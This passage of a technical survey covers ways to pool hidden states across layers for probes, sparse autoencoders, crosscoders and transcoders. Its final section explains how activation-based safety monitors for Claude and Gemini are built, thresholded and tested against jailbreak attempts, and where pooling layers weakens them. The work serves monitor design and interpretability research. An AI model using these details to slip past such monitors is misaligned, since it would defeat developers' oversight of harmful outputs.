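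In a 32-layer model with 4,096 dimensions, the price of concatenation is 131,072 weights instead of 4,096. When a linear probe has more weights than training examples, it can generally fit any labels, even random ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes on three datasets with between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, far fewer than 131,072. Overfitting was noticeable even with a single layer. Without a penalty on the weights, the probe's AUROC was 0.928, and with a strong penalty on the best layer it was 0.952. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

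Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, warned that probes with too many features could overfit. In one image model, where some layers had hundreds of thousands of features, they gave each probe a random 1,000. They also considered it premature to use "multi-layer probes", meaning probes with several layers of their own. Training such a probe is not a convex problem, so it can get stuck in a solution that isn't the best one. A linear probe on concatenated states avoids this problem because it is a single linear classifier.

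Projecting each state to a few dimensions before concatenating keeps the combined vector small. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 32 layers of Llama 7B. Projecting each layer to 128 dimensions leaves 4,096 numbers, as many as in a single full-width state. The probe's AUROC on trivia questions was 82.7 out of 100, compared with 83.1 for a full-width probe with 32 times as many parameters.

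### Attention over layers and one probe per layer

Attention over layers replaces the fixed weights of ScalarMix with weights α_l(x) that depend on the input, so it can use a signal that appears at different layers in different texts. But the right layer has to be identifiable from the states themselves, and the training problem is not convex.

The details of the weighting matter. In the simplest design that Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tested, a layer's score is tanh(w·v_l), where v_l summarises the layer's states over all tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no layer can have more than e² = 7.4 times the weight of another. They applied it to 29 summaries, one for the embedding and one for each of 28 layers, so a single layer can get a weight of at most

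e / (e + 28/e) = 0.21.

A one-layer signal therefore shrinks to about a fifth of its size even when the weighting works perfectly, compared with 1/29 under plain averaging. The larger design, multi-head attention, has no such limit. Its heads also transform the states separately, so it can in principle subtract one layer from another.

The remaining option is to train one linear probe per layer and average the scores of K layers:

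(1/K) Σ_l σ(w_l·h_l + b_l),

where σ turns each score into a probability. Each probe has its own direction and sign, so the signal need not look the same at every layer. Together, the probes have as many weights as a concatenated probe on the same layers, but each one is trained on a single layer, so overfitting doesn't get worse as layers are added.

Probes trained separately also can't learn to subtract one layer from another. In the detection example, a probe at a layer without the cue learns to ignore that layer, so the detection ratio stays at δ. A jointly trained probe would give the layer a negative weight and raise the ratio to at least 3.2δ. A probe that ignores its layer gives every text the same score, which doesn't change how the texts rank. But a probe that has overfitted at an uninformative layer adds noise, which is a reason to drop it. *Telling FIBS* averages only the probes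 whose training loss is below 0.6, compared with 0.69 for guessing on balanced data.

The table compares the operations for 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions, leaving out constant terms.

| Operation | Numbers kept per token | Weights to train | What happens to a one-layer signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, with or without rescaling | 4,096 | 4,096 | Shrinks to 1/32 |
| Maximum | 4,096 | 4,096 | Survives where it sets a coordinate's maximum |
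| ScalarMix | 4,096 | 4,128 | Can survive, but without subtraction |
| Attention with one scoring vector | 4,096 | 8,192 | Depends on the weight its layer gets |
| Concatenation | 131,072 | 131,072 | Survives, and subtraction is possible |
| Averaged scores | 32 | 131,072 in 32 separate fits | Survives, but without subtraction |

The small storage figures for ScalarMix, attention and averaged scores apply only after training. Until then, the developer needs the states of every layer to learn the weights.

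### When averaging is safe

Averaging states across layers works well if the signal keeps the same direction and sign and a similar scale at every layer, and if it doesn't matter which layer the signal appears in. Each condition can be tested on a labelled sample before the separate layers are discarded.

One way to test persistence is to train a separate probe at each layer and check that all of them work on held-out data. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, predicting how strongly the model preferred one task to another. The correlation between predicted and measured preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and peaked at 0.835 at layer 29. By this test alone, nearly all of the network's layers would be suitable for averaging.

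The signal's direction, however, changed with depth. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the probe directions at layers 29 to 59 had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between adjacent layers. The directions at layers 2 to 17 were close to orthogonal to them. If n layers contain equally strong signals whose directions have a cosine of c with one another, averaging keeps a share of

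√(c + (1 − c)/n).

For ten layers, this is 91% when c is 0.8, 74% when c is 0.5 and 32% when c is 0.

The cosine between probes trained at two layers only roughly measures how similar the signal's direction is at each, because a probe also tilts away from noisy directions, and the noise differs between layers. A more direct test is to apply a probe trained at one layer, unchanged, to another. In Gemma, this worked well among layers from about 26 onwards and poorly between early and late layers.

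A signal can also keep its axis but reverse its sign. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false statements of this kind almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

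If a monitor averaged the scores of layers 4 to 20, the early layers' scores would counteract the middle layers' scores on negated statements, and a test with only affirmative statements wouldn't reveal the problem. Testing each layer's probe separately on every kind of text that matters would reveal it as an AUROC below 0.5.

To check the effect of scale, one can compare how much the readings vary along the shared direction at each layer, then train the pooled probe with and without rescaling. If the results differ considerably, a few layers with large values were dominating the average.

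Averaging discards the order of the layers, so a monitor that uses the mean can't distinguish a model that moves from a wrong answer to a right one from a model that does the opposite. Researchers can test whether order matters by training one detector on the concatenated states and another on the same states with the layers shuffled at random for each text. If shuffling lowers accuracy, which layers the signal appears in carries information that the mean discards.

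In the study of preferences in Gemma, for example, the researchers replaced the state at the end of the user's turn with the one from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, but almost never from layer 35 onwards. Probes could still read the preference well after layer 35. An average over layers 26 to 59 would therefore show what the model prefers, but not whether the choice could still change.

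### Comparisons on real tasks

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of ways to combine layers. Their probes classify answers as correct or hallucinated using the state at the last token. The table gives the average AUROC over three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.918 |
| Middle layer only | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
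| Average score of all layers | 0.944 |
| Average score of the five best layers in cross-validation | 0.954 |
| Attention over all layers | 0.928 |

Averaging five good layers barely improved on the best one, with gains of 0.0004 to 0.0086 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. The detection example gives a gain of about this size. Averaging five readings with a noise correlation of 0.95 improves the detection ratio by 2.1%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.952 to about 0.955 if the noise is normally distributed. Averaging is still useful because nobody has to know the best layer in advance. Averaging all layers was worse than using the best one, presumably because some of them were less informative.

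These results favour averaging partly because the hallucination signal spanned several neighbouring layers. They also come from answers written in advance, and the direction learned from those answers did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.477) in a small test on answers that Qwen2.5-7B generated itself. Lee and colleagues trained the attention probe on somewhat less data than the others, which may have lowered its accuracy slightly.

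Suresh and colleagues, who designed that attention probe, compared it with two simpler ways of reading all layers of Llama 7B. On trivia questions, taking the maximum gave an AUROC of 77.4 out of 100, projecting and concatenating gave 82.6 to 83.1, and attention gave up to 82.0. They report that attention generalised better to questions from another domain. But it beat a concatenated probe of similar size by 0.6 points on one test and 1.4 on the other, which is within the variation between training runs. All the methods scored below 58 on those tests, where guessing gives 50.

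No operation is always best in image models either. Vessio trained four kinds of classifier on a frozen vision transformer to recognise the style of paintings. Concatenation reached an accuracy of 81.7%, ScalarMix 80.8% and input-dependent attention 79.7%, compared with 66.5% for the last layer alone. In two smaller networks trained together with their classifiers, the four differed by about one percentage point or less. Vessio didn't test the best single layer, so part of the large gain on paintings may come from access to a better layer than the last.

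Meyoyan and Del Corro found a much larger advantage for attention in probes that detected toxic prompts in three language models. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic prompts that were flagged with the share of flagged prompts that were toxic.

| Model | Mean or maximum | Attention with one scoring vector | Multi-head attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
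| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on hallucinations. Meyoyan and Del Corro used the same operation to combine first the tokens and then the layers, so the gain could come entirely from how the tokens were combined. A toxic phrase may occupy only a few tokens of a long prompt, and averaging over tokens dilutes it just as averaging over layers dilutes a signal present in only one layer. Separating the two effects would require changing the operation for layers while keeping the one for tokens fixed.

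The kind of vector averaged can matter more than the choice of layers. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made one vector for each text by averaging over tokens and layers, without any training. On 14 tasks such as search and clustering, averaging the hidden states of all layers of Llama 2 7B gave a mean score of 31.3. Averaging the attention values, the vectors that attention mixes to produce its output, gave 50.1. Choosing the best layers raised each score by only about two points. Attention computes its values from the normalised state at each layer, so their average is less distorted by massive activations and by the growth in the state's length across layers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from this and how much from what the values contain.

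## Sparse dictionaries shared across layers

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders can find signals that nobody has labelled, but autoencoders trained separately for each layer learn largely the same features. Several newer designs share one dictionary across layers, which uses fewer latents and gives evidence about how many layers individual features persist through in the residual stream.

### Why separate dictionaries repeat one another

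If layer 3 writes a vector that persists to layer 20, the autoencoder at every layer in between has to reconstruct that vector and uses a latent for it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five successive layers. Two features are present at all five layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present at the last three. Separate autoencoders for each layer need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features, and most of the causal links between the latents connect a feature's latent to its copy one layer later.

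Matching copies of a feature across separately trained dictionaries is difficult, partly because training runs differ by chance. Training one dictionary shared across layers avoids the need for matching. The three main designs for a shared dictionary differ in what they show about the layers where a latent is active.

| Design | What a latent reads | What it reconstructs | What it shows about layers |
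|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer autoencoder | One state at a time | The same state | The layers where a fixed direction is active, for each token |
| Crosscoder | The states of all layers together | All of those states | A profile across layers that is the same for every token |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | Where the latent starts, and a fixed profile of where it writes |

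### One autoencoder for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the states of all layers, using the same weights for each:

z_l = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (h_l − b))), ĥ_l = W_dec z_l + b.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A latent stands for the same direction at every layer, but its activation can vary between layers. The researchers expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active at later layers.

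They trained these autoencoders on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The main runs used 64 latents per dimension of the stream (32,768 for the smallest Pythia) and k = 32. Most runs used a billion tokens of text. They standardised the states and measured the error as a share of each state's variance, so that later layers, whose states have larger norms, did not dominate training. Training one shared autoencoder on all layers takes about as much computation as training a separate one for each layer on the same tokens.

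The table shows how much variance the reconstructions did not explain and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstructions replaced the real states at a layer.

| Model | Variance missed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 8–11% | 0.40–0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | 9% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 0.35 |

An increase of 0.40 in cross-entropy loss multiplies perplexity by 1.5, and an increase of 1.48 multiplies it by 4.4. For the three smallest Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each layer. The shared autoencoder did about as well at each layer as the one trained for that layer, though the comparison leaves out the last layer.

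### Active at many layers on average, at one layer per token

For latent j at token t, Lawson and colleagues divided the activation at each layer by the total over all layers:

P(layer l | t, j) = z_j(t, l) / Σ_m z_j(t, m).

These shares form a probability distribution over layers. Its variance is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. For each latent, the law of total variance splits the variance pooled over all tokens into two parts:

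Var(layer) = E[Var(layer | token)] + Var(E[layer | token]).

The first part is the average spread across layers at a single token. The second measures how much the latent's average layer varies from token to token.

Suppose a latent is equally active at layers 1 and 2 for one token, and equally active at layers 5 and 6 for another. The variance across layers is 0.25 at each token, and the average layers, 1.5 and 5.5, have a variance of 4. The pooled variance is therefore 4.25, and only 6% of it comes from the spread at a single token. A second latent that is equally active at all six layers for both tokens has a pooled variance of 2.9, all of which comes from the spread at a single token. Pooling over tokens makes the first latent look more widely spread than the second, although it is active at only two layers for each token.

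Real latents mostly resemble the first case. Over 10 million tokens, the pooled variance of a typical latent was 54% to 88% of the variance over all latents together. It would be zero if each latent were active at only one layer. But the spread at a single token made up only about 1% to 10% of a latent's pooled variance. On the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", a much larger proportion of latents were active at just one layer.

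Pooled statistics can therefore make a latent look persistent across layers when it is not. Averaging the states across layers would dilute a latent that is active at only one layer per token, even if it appeared at every layer somewhere in the test data. Using only the layer where the latent is most often active would also miss it at many tokens.

The pooled share broadly rose with model size, consistent with the higher cosines between neighbouring states in larger models. Among other measures of spread, the entropy of the distribution over layers rose only slightly with size, and the number of layers at which a latent was active more often than a set threshold showed no clear trend. Variance also depends on the distance between layers, so a latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25, while one active at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of 0.67.

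One possible reason latents switch off is that the directions in the residual stream drift with depth. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens, which corrects for such drift, before encoding the states of three Pythia models. They expected latents to be active at more layers. The share at a single token did rise, but the pooled share fell to around 40%, and the overall pattern hardly changed. This result doesn't rule out drift, because the lens is trained only to match the model's next-token prediction and may leave other information misaligned.

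Competition between latents is another possible reason. TopK keeps only the 32 largest latents per state, so a latent can drop out because later layers have written something larger, even if its vector is still in the residual stream. Consistent with this, latents were active at more layers when k was larger, up to a point.

The autoencoder could also have learned a separate copy of the same feature for each layer. Few pairs of latents had similar directions, which is evidence against copies, but comparing directions would not detect copies whose directions differ. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its information has left the stream.

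### Crosscoders

Lawson and colleagues first tried concatenating the states of all layers, but abandoned this because a single set of latents would then describe every layer at once, with no separate activation to plot for each. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues accepts this limitation and gives every latent a separate decoder vector for each layer:

z = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l h_l + b_enc), ĥ_l = W_dec,l z + b_l.

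The training loss is

Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + Σ_i z_i Σ_l ‖d_(i,l)‖,

where d_(i,l) is latent i's decoder vector at layer l. A latent can point in different directions at different layers, and it counts as one feature because it is active on the same tokens.

In the three-layer example, the latent for the cue would have the decoder vector (0, 2) at layer 1 and zero at layers 2 and 3. The crosscoder keeps the whole transient signal, as concatenation does. But a latent's relative strengths across layers are the same for every token. If the cue appeared at layer 1 in some texts and layer 2 in others, the crosscoder would need two latents or would merge the two cases into one. A crosscoder therefore cannot directly show the variation between tokens that the multi-layer autoencoder revealed.

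Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of latents, it had a considerably lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, which they take as evidence of redundant structure across layers. But each crosscoder latent needs weights for all 18 layers, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers did not improve this trade-off. They describe all these results as preliminary.

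A latent's profile is the length of its decoder vector at each layer. Most profiles peaked at one layer and fell off on both sides, sometimes abruptly but often gradually, and many remained substantial at most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted considerably, even between layers where the latent remained strong. One latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream does not simply pass these features along unchanged.

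Drift makes averaging riskier, but the original direction may still be present. Suppose that when a cue is present, layer 1 writes (0, 2) and layer 2 leaves it there and adds (3, 0). The decoder vector rotates 56 degrees, from (0, 2) to (3, 2), but a probe on the second coordinate still detects the cue at both layers.

A crosscoder also reconstructs some layers better than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. The crosscoder's reconstructions recovered more than 90% of the MLP's contribution to the loss in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. An average over all layers would hide this difference, so a monitor that uses a crosscoder needs a separate check at each layer.

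### Formed jointly, or formed early and amplified?

A feature's profile can grow over several layers in two ways. The layers may each compute part of the feature in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and consider it natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. Alternatively, one layer may compute the feature and later layers may amplify it.

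Suppose a feature has strength 1, 2 and 3 after three successive layers. If each layer adds 1 by computing the feature independently from the same inputs, removing the first layer's contribution leaves a strength of 2 after the third layer. If the second and third layers only amplify what they receive, removing the first layer's contribution leaves nothing. The crosscoder's decoder vectors are the same in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that resolving the ambiguity will require more research, ideally tracing the circuits that produce the feature.

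In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between a feature that persists and one that several layers form together. They found no published limit on how many features a model can store across layers. Existing limits apply to the width of a single representation, so they don't show how much more a monitor could recover by reading several layers jointly.

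### Which layers a crosscoder latent depends on

A long decoder vector at a layer shows that the latent helps to reconstruct that layer, but not that it reads anything from it. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both with the same formula:

coherence = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l.

For norm coherence, S_l is the length of the decoder vector at layer l. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the latent's activation when zeros replace that layer's state in the crosscoder's input. Both measures range from 1, for a single layer, to the number of layers. With eight layers, if removing one layer changes a latent's activation by 80% and removing any other changes it by 10%, the latent's functional coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 1.9.

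Standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M had an average norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of about 2. Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn features that span layers. They propose two changes. The first ties the weights together through small matrices, one for each coordinate j, latent i and layer l:

W_(j,i,l) = trace(P_j Q_i R_l).

Changing R_l affects all latents at once, so the latents can no longer treat each layer independently. The second change hides each layer's state from the encoder with probability p during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct that state. A latent that depends on one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden.

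Functional coherence doubled only when the researchers made both changes. In Gemma 2 2B, latents with high functional coherence responded to concepts such as US states and cities, while those with low coherence responded to surface patterns such as digits. The table gives the average F1 score on six classification tasks in which individual latents were used to tell the classes apart.

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Tied weights | Tied weights and hiding (p = 0.05) |
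|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Tied weights alone gave the best classification scores but did not raise functional coherence, so the gain doesn't come from latents reading more layers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Low functional coherence may indicate redundancy. If a feature is equally readable at all eight layers, the crosscoder can read it from one layer and use it to reconstruct the other seven. As the detection example in the previous section showed, reading more layers adds little when they share nearly all their noise, so spreading the encoder weights across layers gains little in training. A digit is a plausible case, because the embedding already identifies it. Functional coherence shows which layers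 the crosscoder depends on, but other layers may hold the same information.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder reconstructs states, so its decoder vectors mix what a layer wrote with what it inherited. Cross-layer transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define them as follows, with x_l for the residual stream at layer l:

z_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l), m̂_l = W_dec,1→l z_1 + ... + W_dec,l→l z_l.

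JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. In a model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP outputs with these predictions, and the altered model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

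To trace how a model produces one particular answer, researchers keep its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and add the remaining errors back in. This produces a graph of how strongly each active latent influences the others and the output. If the MLPs of several successive layers keep strengthening the same direction, separate transcoders represent this as a chain of latents, each feeding the next. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the chain with one latent at the start that writes to all the later layers. Shi, Li and colleagues cite an example of a seven-step chain collapsing in this way.

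The shorter graph no longer shows when the latent has its effect. The strength of the arrow from latent s to latent t is

z_s Σ_l d_(s→l) · J_l e_t,

where d_(s→l) is what s writes at layer l, e_t is the direction that t reads, and J_l accounts for the route between them. The sum runs over all the layers to which s writes before t reads. A latent that writes 1, 0.5 and 0.5 at three successive layers gets the same arrow as one that writes 2 at the last of them. Someone choosing which layers to monitor would have to look up the separate decoder vectors. The graph also does not explain why attention moved information from one token to another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

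More seriously, the graph can leave out an intermediate step that the model uses. For example, if a model works out the Eiffel Tower's local currency by computing "France" in one layer and "euro" in a later one, a transcoder latent that detects the tower could predict both directly. The reconstruction would be correct, but the graph would show no influence of "France" on "euro". Erasing "France" between the two layers would then change the model's answer in a way that the graph does not predict.

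*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this kind of shortcut in a small model whose true computation was known, and found that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used shows how this could happen. For each latent it is proportional to

tanh(c ‖d_s‖ z_s),

where d_s joins the decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector. Writing equally strongly to nine layers makes d_s only three times as long, so the penalty at most triples. Nine separate latents would cost nine times as much as one. The penalty that Lindsey and colleagues used for crosscoders adds the lengths for each layer instead, so it has no such discount.

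The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing the strength of individual latents' directions in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. The shortcut matters most for a monitor that has to detect the intermediate step.

Cross-layer transcoders can also trace what makes a probe respond. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built one graph for a toxicity probe at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and another for the next token. Removing the latents found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token in any test prompt. Removing those found only in the next-token graph always changed the token but left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's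 latents changed the token in 25% of cases. Judging latents only by their effect on the next token could therefore discard latents that matter for monitoring.

### Measuring what the stream carries forward

A different approach is to predict a later state from an earlier one and study how well the prediction works for each feature. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted linear maps between the states of Gemma 2 2B at the same token, k layers apart:

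ĥ_(l+k) = T h_l + b.

They compared the real state's projection on the directions of selected sparse autoencoder latents at the later layer, d·h_(l+k), with the projection predicted by the map, d·ĥ_(l+k). If the map explains nearly all the variance in a feature's projection, the earlier state already held that feature in linear form. If it doesn't, later layers probably created the feature or transformed it nonlinearly.

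Maps from one or four layers earlier explained more than 95% of the variance for a significant number of features at layer 10. Fewer features were predicted this well over longer distances or at deeper layers. Layer 21 was an unexplained exception, where the average prediction was worst from ten layers earlier and improved again from further back. Replacing five of the 256 states in a text with predictions from ten layers earlier caused 7.1% as much damage as setting those states to zero. For distances below five layers, it caused less than 1.2% as much.

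They also estimated how many dimensions of the stream take part in this transport:

d_eff = (Σ_i ρ_i²)² / Σ_i ρ_i⁴,

where the ρ_i are correlations between matched directions at the two layers. For layer 10, the result was 2,198 of 2,304 dimensions from the layer before, 1,453 from seven layers before and 1,291 from ten. However, d_eff measures how evenly the correlation is spread across directions and says little about how strong it is. If every ρ_i² were 0.5, it would be 2,304, the same as for perfect transport.

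These results are compatible with the finding that a multi-layer autoencoder's latents are often active at only one layer for a given token, because information can persist while the latent that represents it changes. A transport map may rotate and rescale features, but a latent of the shared autoencoder has to keep its direction and remain among the 32 strongest to stay active. Successful transport doesn't make averaging safe, because the map T may have rotated the feature.

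Transport maps can mistake new features for carried ones, and carried ones for new. A feature that later layers build by adding up earlier features counts as carried, because a linear map can predict it. A feature that attention brings from another token can count as new, because the map uses only the same token. The study also covers only one model.

### Training dictionaries on the remainder

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, used the same kind of prediction to remove repeated content before training. For each pair of successive selected layers, they fitted a linear map and trained the later autoencoder only on what the map could not predict:

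r_later = h_later − (A h_earlier + c).

They reconstruct the later state by applying the map to the earlier reconstruction and adding the autoencoder's output. They tested this "residualized" autoencoder on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and on layers four, six or eight apart in Gemma-2-9B. Each autoencoder had 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary | Residualized |
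|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Classification from five latents, Pythia, k = 40 | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Classification from one latent, Gemma, layers four apart | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Increase in loss with all selected layers replaced, Gemma | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |

Residualized autoencoders explained less of the states' variance than ordinary ones, but in Gemma their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions about half as much. In Pythia, they did better only when k was at least 160. With fewer active latents, the autoencoder probably missed too much of the new content, and the linear map could not restore it. The latents within each Pythia dictionary also overlapped less. At k = 80, a latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent averaged 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary autoencoders.

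Ordinary autoencoders mostly did better than residualized ones in one test. When Poduval and colleagues switched off latents to try to remove a misleading attribute from Pythia's states, the residualized versions scored lower at every k. They suggest that switching off these latents can also remove useful information.

Training on the remainder can also hide erasure. In the three-layer example, h_2 is the same with and without the cue. A linear map predicts it perfectly, so the remainder is zero and the dictionary at layer 2 has nothing to learn. But the update f_2 differs between the two texts, so a dictionary trained on updates could record the removal.

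The choice of layers also limits what both ordinary and residualized autoencoders can detect. If layer 7 of Pythia-1.4B writes a signal and layer 11 erases it, dictionaries at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 never receive that signal directly. They can detect it only if other layers have used it and left some trace.

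## Combining layers in safety monitors

A safety monitor can only flag what it reads, so its designer has to decide which layers to include and how to merge them. Anthropic built a monitor that reads every layer, Google's reads one, and the research organisation FAR.AI tested monitors that read six.

### From activations to an alarm

An activation monitor runs alongside the model and reuses vectors that the model computes anyway. For each token, it goes through five steps:

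1. It copies the activations at the chosen layers.
2. It merges the layers, or keeps them separate until each has its own score.
3. A probe turns the activations into a score for the token.
4. The monitor combines the scores of successive tokens.
5. If the combined score passes a threshold, the monitor stops the reply or sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate checker.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Anthropic's Claude models that uses a linear probe on the concatenated states of all layers. It is meant to detect conversations that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

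The monitor tracks a moving average of the probe's scores so that a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. The average is e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_(t−1), where z_t is the probe's score at token t and α is the weight on the newest score. Training instead uses the plain average of the last 16 scores.

The training labels apply to whole conversations, although the harmful part may come late. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless openings of harmful conversations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by exp(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ is a constant, so that training concentrates on the tokens with the highest averaged scores. The probe performed worst when both the averaging and the weighting were removed.

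The threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the probe flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For Google's monitor, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

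A nearly unchanged AUROC is poor evidence that pooling layers was harmless, because a small loss of signal can greatly reduce the share of harmful conversations a monitor catches at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless conversations are normally distributed, with means 4 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.998, and a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless conversations catches 82% of harmful ones. If pooling reduces the gap to 3 standard deviations, the AUROC falls only to 0.983, but the monitor catches just 46% of harmful conversations at the same false-alarm rate.

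With a second checker, the first threshold can be relaxed. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the whole system would have refused only 0.05% of requests. But the second checker examines only the conversations that the probe passes on, so it cannot recover a signal lost at the first stage.

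### More layers caught more jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues tested how many layers the probe needs, using Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get around the model's safeguards. They recalibrated each probe to the same 0.1% false alarm rate. With a probe on all layers concatenated, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

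This is the most direct evidence that a safety monitor can benefit from reading many layers, but it doesn't show why. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Some layers may contain a signal that is missing from the others.
- The extra layers may let the probe subtract noise that the layers share, as in the earlier example where subtracting a neighbouring layer worked better than averaging.
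- Later layers compute nonlinear functions of earlier states. A linear probe can't compute such functions itself, so reading more layers may give it a more useful form of information that one layer already held.

The number of weights also complicates the experiment, because each layer adds as many weights as the stream has dimensions. Extra weights alone don't make a linear probe more powerful, since concatenating 46 copies of the same layer would multiply the weights by 46 without allowing any new decision rules. Different layers do allow new rules, so the experiment changes both the number of weights and the available information.

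Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first randomly projects the concatenated states down to the width of one layer, so the probe has no more weights than a one-layer probe. If it still does better than the one-layer probe, the number of weights isn't the reason. The second trains a small nonlinear probe on one layer. With 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions, the concatenated probe has 188,416 weights, about as many as an MLP with 46 hidden neurons that reads a single layer. If that MLP matches the concatenated probe, the single layer already held the information.

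The experiment also compares concatenating many layers with concatenating few, and shows that leaving layers out can weaken a monitor. It does not include an average of all the layers, so it does not show how much averaging them would weaken the monitor.

Computing cost is no reason to merge layers once a monitor is in use. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the all-layer probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model that could serve as a separate classifier, needs about 8 billion, which is 21,000 times as many. (They attribute the 46 layers to Gemma 3 27B. The released model has 62 layers of 5,376 dimensions, which would raise the probe's cost to about 667,000 operations and hardly affect the comparison.)

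Averaging the states first would save only about half of this tiny amount of computation, because the monitor would still have to add up all 46 vectors. The monitor also doesn't need to hold the concatenated vector in memory, because it can compute each layer's share of the score as that layer finishes and add it to a running total.

### Four probes on the same six layers

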